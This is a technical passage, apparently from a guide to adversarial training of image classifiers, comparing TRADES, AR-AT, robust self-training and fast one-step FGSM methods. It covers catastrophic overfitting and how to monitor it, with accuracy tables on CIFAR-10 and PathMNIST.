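Training can't lower these rates directly, because each answer is either right or wrong, which gives no useful gradient. TRADES replaces each rate with a smooth quantity that is at least as large. With two classes, the sign of a score $f(x)$ gives the answer. The natural error is replaced by the average of the usual loss $\phi(f(x)\,y)$, where $\phi(a)=\log_2(1+e^{-a})$ is at least 1 whenever $a$ is zero or negative. For the boundary error, if $x$ lies within ε of the boundary, the attacker can reach a point $x'$ where the score is zero or has the opposite sign. The product $f(x)f(x')$ is then zero or negative, so $\phi(f(x)f(x'))$ is at least 1. The largest value of $\phi(f(x)f(x'))$ the attacker can reach from each $x$, averaged over all $x$, is therefore at least as large as the boundary error.

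With many classes, $f(x)$ becomes the list of predicted probabilities, and the training problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(f(x),y)\;+\;\beta\max_{x'} L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term penalizes errors in labeling the unaltered picture. The second doesn't use the label and penalizes any difference between the predictions for the unaltered and the attacked picture. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. Mądry's loss is computed only on the attacked picture. The attack is also different, since it now searches for the $x'$ whose prediction differs most from $f(x)$. At $x'=x$ the two predictions are the same and the gradient is zero, so the attack has to start from a tiny random shift of $x$.

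Zhang and colleagues illustrate the extremes of β with a line cut into strips of width ε whose labels alternate. A β close to zero leads to a classifier that follows the strips. It is always right on clean inputs but always wrong under attack, because every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label. A very large β leads to a classifier that answers +1 everywhere, which is wrong half the time with or without an attack.

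### What the weight buys

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, on CIFAR-10 with ten different weights. These are seven of them:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) | Robust points gained per clean point lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 2.0 |
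| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 0.3 |

Up to a weight of about 2, robust accuracy rises by two or more points for each point of clean accuracy lost. Above 3, it rises by less than one. Going from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.4 points, about the difference between repeated runs.

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depends on the data, so a weight chosen on an easy data set may work badly on a harder one. On MNIST, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

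In a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, raising the weight from 1 to 6 increased the natural error from 11.4% to 15.1% and reduced the boundary error from 39.5% to 28.3%. Ordinary training of the same network gave 95.3% clean accuracy, so clean accuracy was 6.7 points lower with a weight of 1 and 10.4 points lower with a weight of 6.

### Asking for less than an unchanged output

Some later methods try to recover clean accuracy by letting the network's output change a little under attack. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, measured how far perturbing a picture moves a network's logits, the raw class scores before they are converted to probabilities. In an ordinarily trained network under random noise, the logits moved further for pictures the network then misclassified, but in an adversarially trained network under PGD, they moved less for misclassified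 pictures.

Wang and Liu conclude that adversarial training pushes too hard for unchanged outputs on these difficult pictures. A simpler explanation for the small moves among the failures is that a picture close to the boundary needs only a small move to cross it. The small moves therefore don't prove Wang and Liu's conclusion, and the case for their method has to rest on its results.

The method, RPAT, adds a penalty to the usual loss. It takes the picture $\tilde{x}$ halfway between the clean picture $x$ and the attacked picture $x'$, and compares the change in the logits $z$ over the two halves:

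$$\left(\frac{z(\tilde{x})-z(x)}{0.5}-\frac{z(x')-z(\tilde{x})}{0.5}\right)^2$$

Suppose the score for the correct class falls from 4 to 2 under attack. If the score is 3 at the halfway point, the penalty is zero. If it is 3.8, the score falls by 0.2 in the first half and 1.8 in the second, and the penalty is 3.2², or about 10. The network can therefore respond to the attack without penalty if it responds evenly.

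In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied boundary samples, which are training pictures that a network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can make it misclassify. Weakening the attack on these pictures during training hardly changed the network's final robustness, and a suitably weakened attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on all the other pictures badly damaged robustness.

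The RAAT method gives boundary samples a smaller fixed budget and adds a second penalty. It makes two randomly altered versions of a picture, for example with different crops, attacks both and blends the results. The penalty encourages the network's prediction for the blend to match the blend of its predictions for the two versions before the attack.

Both papers used the same ResNet-18 baselines on CIFAR-10. The robust accuracy figures come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone.

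| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 79.67% | 47.62% |
| Mądry's loss | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| Mądry's loss with RPAT | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| RAAT | 83.69% | 47.94% |

Ordinary training reaches about 95% on CIFAR-10 with somewhat larger networks, so the baseline loses roughly 12 points of clean accuracy. RPAT recovers only 0.3 of those points and RAAT 0.8, and each adds a little over one point of robust accuracy. With a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, RAAT raised clean accuracy from 87.49% to 87.54%, which is well within the variation between runs.

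RPAT's gains also depend on the loss it is added to. With TRADES, it raised clean accuracy by 0.35 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.15. With MART, a related loss that focuses on misclassified images, it lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.3.

### Separating clean and attacked pictures inside the network

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) recovered more of the lost accuracy in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*. They studied penalties on the difference between a network's internal representations of a clean picture and its attacked copy. Training can reduce such a penalty by moving the attacked representation towards the clean one, as intended, or by moving the clean one towards the attacked one, which makes clean pictures harder to classify. In their tests, the penalty and the classification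 loss pushed more than 40% of the network's parameters in opposite directions. Their method, AR-AT, treats the clean representation as a constant, so the penalty moves only the attacked one.

They found a second conflict in batch normalization, a type of layer that rescales its inputs using the mean and spread of the current batch. Clean and attacked pictures have different statistics, and statistics computed from a mixture fit neither. AR-AT therefore uses separate normalization layers for the two during training. At test time it uses the layers for attacked pictures on every input, because nobody knows which inputs are attacks.

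The one-way penalty helped only when combined with separate normalization. With a simple penalty, ResNet-18 scored 82.9% on clean pictures and 46.5% under AutoAttack. The one-way penalty alone lowered both figures slightly, separate normalization alone gave 84.4% and 48.0%, and the two together gave 85.5% and 49.3%. With further refinements, AR-AT reached 87.8% and 49.0%, compared with 81.3% and 48.5% for TRADES in the same experiments.

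On WideResNet-34-10, AR-AT reached 90.9% clean accuracy and 50.8% robust accuracy, while TRADES reached 84.3% and 51.8%. Averaging the network's weights during training changed AR-AT's figures to 90.1% and 54.0%, but Waseda and colleagues didn't apply weight averaging to TRADES. Zhang and colleagues measured 95.3% clean accuracy for ordinary training of this architecture, so AR-AT still loses about 5 points. The method also doesn't transfer directly to transformers, which generally have no batch normalization.

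Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, question whether a network should have to put a picture and its attacked copy in the same class. They add a spare class for each original class, such as a second "cat" class for attacked cats, and count either as "cat" in the final answer. The step that merges the classes runs outside the network, where an attacker's gradients don't reach it, which they regard as an added protection. A tester should still include this step in the attack, because moving a cat into the spare cat class doesn't change the final answer.

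### Unlabelled pictures

If a shortage of examples causes much of the loss, as the evidence on CIFAR-10 suggests, then more pictures should help, even without labels. Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, which works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled pictures.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled pictures.
3. Adversarially train a new network on both collections, with an ordinary loss and a worst-case loss for each.

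The small regression problem from the previous section shows why this can work. The correct weights were (1, 0, 1), the ordinary fit was (0, 0, 1), and the altered example raised the error from 1 to 2.75. Robust self-training still requires the first two weights to add up to 1, but among the solutions that do, it picks the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the ordinary fit. These inputs vary ten times as much in the second coordinate, so a change in the second weight counts ten times as heavily. The solution is (10/11, 1/11, 1), and its error is

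$$1\left(1-\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2+10\left(0-\tfrac{1}{11}\right)^2=\tfrac{1}{11}\approx 0.09$$

In robust self-training, the new model is far better than the one that supplied its labels. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the new model's ordinary error is never higher than the earlier model's, and its error under attack is no higher than its own ordinary error.

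Neural networks come with no such guarantee, but both kinds of accuracy improved on CIFAR-10 when the researchers added 500,000 unlabelled pictures:

| Training method | Clean, labelled only | Clean, with unlabelled | Robust, labelled only | Robust, with unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Mądry's loss | 87.3% | 91.8% | 45.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 63.1% |

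The unlabelled pictures also help the ordinary network, which reaches 96.4% accuracy with them, so that is the fair baseline. Measured this way, the drop in clean accuracy shrinks from 7.9 to 4.6 percentage points with Mądry's loss and from 11.2 to 6.7 with TRADES.

The ordinary loss on the unlabelled pictures is essential. A variant that used these pictures only to train for consistent predictions under attack reached 56.5% robust accuracy but just 83.2% clean accuracy.

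### Generated pictures and the limits of scale

When unlabelled pictures run out, an image generator can produce more. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used this to find out how far robustness on CIFAR-10 can go. Across 238 training runs, they varied the size of the network, the number of generated pictures and the pictures' quality. They then fitted the test loss with formulas such as

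$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. A larger network reduces the first term and more pictures reduce the second. Neither affects $E$, which falls only when the generated pictures become more realistic, and then not to zero.

With good pictures, the fitted exponents $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal, so a developer should enlarge the network and the data set at about the same rate. Earlier record holders had used networks too large for their data. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, reached 71.6%. In adversarial training with ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, each update takes about nine times the computation of an ordinary one.

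The best network, trained on 500 million generated pictures and some real ones, scored 93.68% on clean pictures and 73.71% under AutoAttack. That was the record in 2024. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for AutoAttack results, lists the current records on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The fitted formulas cover only CIFAR-10 and one family of networks, so they don't give a target for ImageNet. The highest clean accuracy on ImageNet among the robust models in Bunzel's 2026 comparison was 84%.

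Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfectly realistic pictures. Getting close to that level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. Such a long extrapolation is weak evidence by itself, but the researchers also checked it against human performance.

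Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that fooled the best network. If we assume they would also have got right the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because the attack had left no recognisable object of the labelled class. In 39% of the invalid pictures, at least two of the three people made the same wrong choice as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

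The 90% figure comes from only three raters, all from the research team, and the attacks targeted the network, so it doesn't measure how well people resist attacks aimed at them. The invalid pictures still matter because adversarial training assumes that the label stays correct within the budget, and at 8/255 on these tiny pictures it sometimes doesn't. This is compatible with Yang's finding that unaltered pictures of different classes are far apart, because an attacked picture of a horse can look like a deer to a person without being close to any picture of a deer in the data set.

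### The perturbation budget

A larger budget forces the network to give up more of the features that an attacker can disturb. Kumano's formula for two overlapping classes makes it possible to calculate the effect for the previous section's example, which combined a sturdy feature with a fragile but very reliable one. The figures given there were for a budget slightly above 0.20. The best robust classifier for each ℓ2 budget has these accuracies:

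| Budget ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.05 | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| 0.10 | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| 0.15 | 96.6% | 86.5% |
| 0.20 | 91.8% | 82.5% |
| 0.30 | 87.8% | 78.0% |

Clean accuracy barely changes at first, because the attacker can't do much to the fragile feature. It drops by almost 5 points between budgets of 0.15 and 0.20, where the budget becomes large enough to cancel that feature's mean of 0.2. Larger budgets reduce it less, and it never falls below 85%. Real networks use many features of different strengths, so their curves are probably smoother, but the accuracy lost to a slightly larger budget can still vary a great deal. Trial runs at two or three budgets around the intended one will show whether a small reduction would preserve much accuracy. The final results should also give accuracy at several budgets.

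Clean accuracy depends on the type of perturbation as well as its size. In Wang and Liu's CIFAR-10 experiments with Mądry's loss, ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 87.8% when trained against ℓ2 attacks and 82.9% when trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

Training can also mix attack strengths. The simplest mixture uses each picture twice, once unaltered and once attacked at full strength. Waseda and colleagues varied the weights of the clean and attacked losses in AR-AT. With equal weights, ResNet-18 scored 88.9% on clean pictures and 51.8% under PGD-20. Cutting the weight of the clean loss to a tenth lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points and raised robust accuracy by 0.5 points. Cutting the weight of the attacked loss to a tenth raised clean accuracy by only 0.2 points and lowered robust accuracy by 5 points, so the attacked pictures should keep their full weight in such a mixture.

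Choosing a separate budget for each picture has had mixed results. MMA, an earlier method, adapts each picture's budget to its distance from the boundary. In a comparison that Wang and Liu compiled for a similar small network, MMA scored 2 points higher than Mądry's loss with weight averaging on clean accuracy (85.5% against 83.5%) but almost 13 points lower on robust accuracy (37.2% against 49.9%). GAIRAT, which instead gives more weight to pictures near the boundary, did worse than Mądry's loss on both measures, with 78.7% clean and 37.7% robust. RAAT avoided such losses by weakening the attack only on pictures that a tiny change can already flip, so it is best to limit budget reductions to a similarly narrow group.

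### Which choice to change first

Before changing anything, it helps to train an ordinary network with the same architecture and data, and to test both it and the adversarially trained network with AutoAttack at the perturbation budget the application requires. The first change depends on which result falls short.

1. If clean accuracy is too low and robust accuracy is higher than necessary, check whether the training budget exceeds what an attacker could realistically do, and reduce it if so. Otherwise lower the TRADES weight.
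2. If robust accuracy is too low and clean accuracy is higher than necessary, raise the TRADES weight until the gain is no larger than the difference between repeated runs. When to stop each run is a separate decision, for TRADES as for other losses.
3. If both are too low, add data. Use unlabelled pictures with robust self-training if they exist and generated ones if they don't, and enlarge the network along with the data set.
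4. If both are too low and there is no more data or computing power, change the loss. For a network with batch normalization, try AR-AT first. RPAT and RAAT are worth trying next, but expect about one point from either.
5. If robust accuracy stays low after all this, look at the attacked pictures that the network gets wrong. If people can't recognise them either, the budget is too large for the data.

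## Using a cheap one-step attack without losing all robustness

The attack takes most of the computing time in adversarial training, so a faster attack leaves room for a larger network, more data or more trial runs. FGSM is the fastest gradient attack. Ordinary training sends each batch through the network once forward and once backward. FGSM training doubles that because the attack needs its own gradient, and PGD-10 training takes eleven passes each way. When Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 8/255, an FGSM run took 12 minutes and a seven-step PGD run took 69.

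Training with FGSM can work almost as well as training with PGD when each attack starts from a random point within the budget. The best network trained this way scored 83.8% on clean pictures and 46.1% under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 82.5% and 50.7% for the network trained with PGD. Plain FGSM, which starts from the unaltered picture, gave 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, a clear case of catastrophic overfitting.

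The failure comes suddenly. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a plain FGSM training run that went well for about 22 epochs. In that time, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so FGSM was nearly as strong an attack as PGD. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

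Stopping training just before the collapse preserves some robustness, but the network misses the rest of its training. Wong and colleagues got 71.1% clean and 38.9% robust accuracy this way, 13 and 7 points below their best FGSM network.

### How the loss bends away from the attack

FGSM measures the slope of the loss at the starting picture and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the edge of the budget. Suppose that the loss of some picture, after a move of $t$ brightness levels in FGSM's direction, is

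$$L(t) = 0.2 + 0.4\,t - 0.05\,t^2$$

The slope at the start is 0.4, so extrapolating in a straight line gives a loss of 3.4 at $t$ = 8. The true loss there is 0.2, the same as before the attack. The loss peaks at 1.0 halfway, at $t$ = 4. In a two-class problem, losses of 0.2 and 1.0 mean that the network gives the correct class a probability of 82% and 37%. The network therefore classifies the clean and FGSM pictures correctly but misclassifies the picture halfway between them.

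Training sees only the picture at $t$ = 8. The collapse then goes as follows:

1. Early in training the loss is nearly linear within the budget, and FGSM finds something close to the worst change.
2. Weight updates bend the loss, and the full step starts to overshoot the peak.
3. The attacked pictures become about as easy as clean ones, so the weight updates amount to ordinary training.
4. Ordinary training raises clean accuracy and removes the robustness the network had. The errors inside the budget never enter the loss, so no update corrects them.

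In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found this kind of bend in a real network. They took a collapsed network trained with ε = 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other lengths. Its accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but was high at 6/255. With steps in the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network does well only at particular step lengths. In collapsed networks, many attacked pictures also have a lower loss than the originals.

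Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure the bending by comparing the gradient at a picture with the gradient at a random point η within the budget:

$$\text{gradient alignment} = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\right]$$

The value is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. It dropped steeply at the moment of collapse. A network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters also collapsed, so collapse requires neither depth nor a huge number of parameters.

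### The collapse batch by batch

Most training logs have one entry per epoch, which is too coarse to show how the network gets from one state to the other. For *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Chao Pan retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out pictures fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches, together with a running average of the weights, and compared the last healthy checkpoint with the next one:

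| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

With checkpoints every 25 batches, the steep part of the fall in robustness took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. About 16% of the pictures that the network had classified robustly became fragile at least 100 batches before the median picture did. These tended to be pictures whose correct class initially had only a small lead.

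The averaged weights stayed robust throughout, at 44% to 46% under PGD-10. Pan used the averaged and current weights to find out what the training loss looks like on the way to the collapse. Write $\bar{w}$ for the average and $w$ for the current weights. The points

$$w(a) = \bar{w} + a\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

form a straight path from one to the other. Pan measured the training loss along twelve such paths, running the FGSM attack afresh at each point. It varied by no more than 7.5%, and it was no lower at the collapsed end. On the paths that led to collapsed weights, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value.

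Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss but sharply reduces robustness. The measurements explain well why training doesn't bring the weights back, but less well why they leave, because a random drift among millions of weights would be unlikely to find the one direction that ruins robustness. Pan also found that plain FGSM training has a persistent bias that eventually shifts the average too, which suggests that something pushes the weights that way.

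The average resists collapse partly because it changes slowly. With Pan's decay rate of 0.9995 per batch, the newest 100 batches make up about 5% of it. In the training curves of 11 other CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and had not collapsed by the end of training in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, they eventually collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could examine.

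### Resetting to the averaged weights

If the averaged weights are still robust when the current weights collapse, training can resume from them. Pan's rule is to measure PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out pictures after each epoch and replace the current weights with the average whenever accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far. At most five resets are allowed, at least three epochs apart.

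The threshold comes from earlier runs, in which healthy runs never dipped by more than 6.5 points and the first bad epoch of every collapse dipped by at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of 8 led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, after the collapse had also damaged the average, and the same run ended at 7.9%. The recovery comes from the reset rather than the detection, since a reset at a fixed epoch, chosen with knowledge of when that run would collapse, worked almost as well.

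Pan combined the reset rule with a one-step method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked pictures. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, ending with about 92.5% clean accuracy and 7.5% under AutoAttack. With resets, all four runs stayed robust, averaging 79.7% clean accuracy and 50.5% under AutoAttack, though only one of them needed any resets. Four runs are weak evidence of reliability, and Pan calculates that the result is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

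The rule doesn't fix plain FGSM training, because the averaged model also loses robustness and each reset returns to a worse model. The best result was 38.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, about what a developer gets by keeping the best averaged checkpoint. The output penalty keeps the averaged model robust, but it needs a third forward pass for every batch.

### Competing explanations

Wong and colleagues suspected that plain FGSM fails because its perturbations lack variety, since it always moves every pixel value up or down by the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD-10 training with the same restriction. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% without the restriction, so full-size changes do no harm if their directions are chosen over several steps.

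They explain the success of random starts by the length of the perturbation. After clipping, a perturbation from a random start is usually shorter than ε in some pixels. With a step of $\alpha = c\,\varepsilon$, its average Euclidean length is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac13+\tfrac{c^2}{2}-\tfrac{c^3}{6}}$$

times that of the plain FGSM perturbation. For Wong's recommended step, $c$ = 1.25, this is 0.89, as if plain FGSM had used a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255. A shorter step reduces the error of the straight-line forecast, which grows roughly with the square of the length. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4% robust accuracy, practically the same as the 45.6% with random starts. For $c$ = 2 the formula gives exactly 1, so the random start no longer shortens anything, and Wong's networks did collapse at that step size.

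Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a different account in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. A network with a backdoor has learned to give a fixed answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about the label. A network could learn to read the label from the perturbation and ignore the picture.

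Three of their experiments on CIFAR-10, all with a budget of 16/255, support this. A penalty that pushed the perturbations of each class away from their common pattern prevented the collapse, and final accuracy under PGD-10 was 34% instead of 0%. A penalty on some unusually large weights found in collapsed networks also prevented it. After a collapse, an epoch of training on clean images let adversarial training recover, just as clean training often repairs networks with backdoors, although Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return.

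One of Zhao and colleagues' measurements fits the class-trigger account badly. If each class had its own trigger, the perturbations of different classes should be easy to tell apart in a collapsed network, but they overlapped completely there and were easy to tell apart only in the healthy network. Zhao and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign that the network processes attacked pictures through a separate route. They also say that class triggers make up only a small part of the perturbation in one of their two training methods.

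*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) offers a third explanation, based on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. After a collapse, the paper's score for the use of these features dropped to 2.1 and robust accuracy fell to almost zero. The paper concludes that the network had forgotten the features, but its evidence for this is a comparison of three checkpoints, which can't show whether the network lost the features before it lost robustness or because it lost robustness. The same idea plays a larger part in explaining robust overfitting.

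The order of events favours the loss of linearity as the explanation for the collapse. In a run that Teymourian and colleagues followed, gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3775, and accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated only around batch 3825. The share of attacked pictures with a lower loss than the originals changed later. The results at different step lengths also point to a loss of linearity. A weak trigger should leave the network's ordinary, mostly correct answer unchanged, but the collapsed network was often wrong at 2/255 and right at 6/255. The shorter FGSM step also prevented the collapse without any penalty on triggers or large weights.

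Linearity doesn't explain why the loss bends in the first place. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) tested the idea that a network might collapse because this lets it keep using easy, fragile features instead of learning harder, robust ones. Its researchers added to each training picture a simple pattern that depended only on the label, and the collapse then occurred at smaller budgets than usual. This result fits the idea, as does the rise in clean accuracy that Pan saw during the collapse. The idea would also explain what drives a network toward collapse, which purely random drift does not. The trigger and feature accounts may then describe how bending the loss benefits a network, while the bend itself disables the attack.

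### Comparing the remedies

Most remedies either keep the loss closer to linear or choose a step that suits a loss that isn't.

**Random starts** add no computation, but robustness still collapses at a larger budget. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, they raised the largest safe budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and robust accuracy at 10/255 was 0%. N-FGSM, a later variant, draws the noise from a wider range and doesn't clip the result back to the budget. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that noise makes the loss more linear, while three other common ways of altering training pictures (Cutout, CutMix and Mixup) do not.

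Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, **gradient alignment** (GradAlign), adds a term to the training loss that penalizes low alignment. Reducing this term requires differentiating the gradient itself, which is slow.

**Adaptive steps** shorten the attack when the loss is curved. ATAS, one such method, sets the step from the size of the gradients. SORA uses second-order information, meaning how the slope changes along the step. If $r$ is the slope after a trial step α divided by the slope before it, and the loss is quadratic, the peak lies at

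$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}$$

In the earlier example, the slope falls from 0.4 to 0.2 after a trial step of 2, so $r$ is 0.5 and the formula gives 4, which is where the peak was. Computing the two slopes separately would take extra passes, so SORA sets the step for the next batch using two gradients that training already computes, one for the attack and one for the weight update. It replaces the numerator with a small constant, caps the resulting α* at twice the budget, and gives each colour value a random step between zero and α*.

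*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods on the same network with the same schedule. All the networks in the next table are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs at ε = 8/255. The row for resets comes from Pan's later study, which used the same protocol.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 min |
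| FGSM with random starts | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| Output penalty with resets | 79.7% | 50.5% | 63 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

The figure for plain FGSM looks harmless only because Pan and Yao averaged the weights and kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. Random starts were unreliable, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs. GradAlign took almost three times as long as N-FGSM to reach the same robustness, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images, it was slower and less robust than PGD. LIET, which removes label information during training, came within half a point of PGD's robust accuracy in little more than a third of the time, but its clean accuracy was slightly lower.

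CIFAR-10 is an easy test, though. Teymourian and colleagues also tried PathMNIST, a data set of small images of tissue samples, with the same budget. They used the same settings for SORA on every data set but allowed adjustments for the other methods. Their training runs differ from Pan and Yao's, so the two tables are not directly comparable.

| Training method | Passes per batch, each way | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST AutoAttack |
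|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random starts | 2 | 82.6% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 1.0% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 79.1% | 44.0% | 74.9% | 1.9% |
| GradAlign | 3 forward, 2 backward | 82.4% | 42.5% | 45.7% | 0.8% |
| ATAS | 2 | 87.3% | 37.3% | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| SORA | 2 | 79.9% | 43.8% | 84.9% | 35.5% |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 83.8% | 42.3% | 83.5% | 40.8% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 79.4% | 46.2% | 77.6% | 50.7% |

N-FGSM and SORA do equally well on CIFAR-10, but SORA is the only one-step method in the table that keeps any useful robustness on PathMNIST. Its adaptive step size explains much of this difference. SORA used the largest permitted step almost throughout CIFAR-10 training but kept changing it on PathMNIST, and without the adaptive step its PathMNIST accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.6% to 17.2%.

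Adding a second attack step, as PGD-2 does, is a simpler remedy. PGD-2 takes 50% more passes than FGSM, and on PathMNIST it was 5 points more robust than SORA with similar clean accuracy. It didn't collapse in any setting where Teymourian and colleagues tried it. For a new kind of data, where nobody knows which one-step method is safe, PGD-2 is the better starting point unless the extra passes would take too much compute.

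Whether one-step training collapses also depends on the network, data and perturbation budget. A small vision transformer trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 didn't collapse, and reached 21.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 22.2% for PGD-2. On PathMNIST, the same transformer scored 8.0% with FGSM and 43.1% with PGD-2. GradAlign worked at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 but collapsed in all three of Zhao's runs at 16/255. A team that changes its data, network or budget should therefore retest its remedy.

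### What to monitor

The basic check measures PGD-10 accuracy on about a thousand held-out pictures after every epoch and compares it with the best value so far. It should use the current weights, because averaged weights can still appear robust for many epochs after a collapse. Pan's 8-point threshold is a reasonable first guess, but a new task needs its own, because how far accuracy dips in a normal run depends on the data and the learning rate. Saving both sets of weights every epoch makes it possible to return to a point before the collapse.

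A collapse of 75 batches is much shorter than an epoch. For an earlier warning, a team can log the cosine between the gradient that the attack uses and the gradient at the attacked picture. Teymourian and colleagues call this PertAlign, and it takes almost no extra compute because training already computes both gradients. Its normal level differs between networks, from about 0.7 in some ResNets to almost 1 in vision transformers, so the warning sign is a sudden fall. Pan tracked a similar cosine, between the training attack's direction and PGD's, and saw it fall from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. Statistics logged once per epoch gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapses.

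Two other signs need no extra computation. FGSM accuracy above clean accuracy is a strong sign of collapse, and a sudden jump in clean accuracy is a reason to run PGD immediately. A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is less informative, since Pan found gaps of 15 points in runs that had not collapsed.

Checking with a three-step attack saves time but can miss the collapse. During the collapse that Pan tracked, accuracy under PGD-3, with steps of 2/255, rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 plummeted, so a developer who relied on PGD-3 would have thought that the network was becoming more robust. This misleading result is an example of gradient masking. In the example with a single direction, small steps would have found the peak easily, but a CIFAR-10 picture can change in 3,072 directions, and the gradients of a collapsed network no longer point towards the harmful ones. Pan suggests that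 the network also becomes so confident that its loss is almost flat around the picture, so a short attack stalls while a longer one still succeeds.

Ten attack steps can also be too few to measure robustness reliably. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM networks scored 18.8% under PGD-10 and 1.9% under AutoAttack. One of Pan's collapsed runs kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 59% on the held-out images until training ended, but on the test set it scored 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. PGD-10 takes little enough compute to run throughout training, but the chosen checkpoint also needs to be tested with AutoAttack.

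## Covering more attacks than the ones used in training

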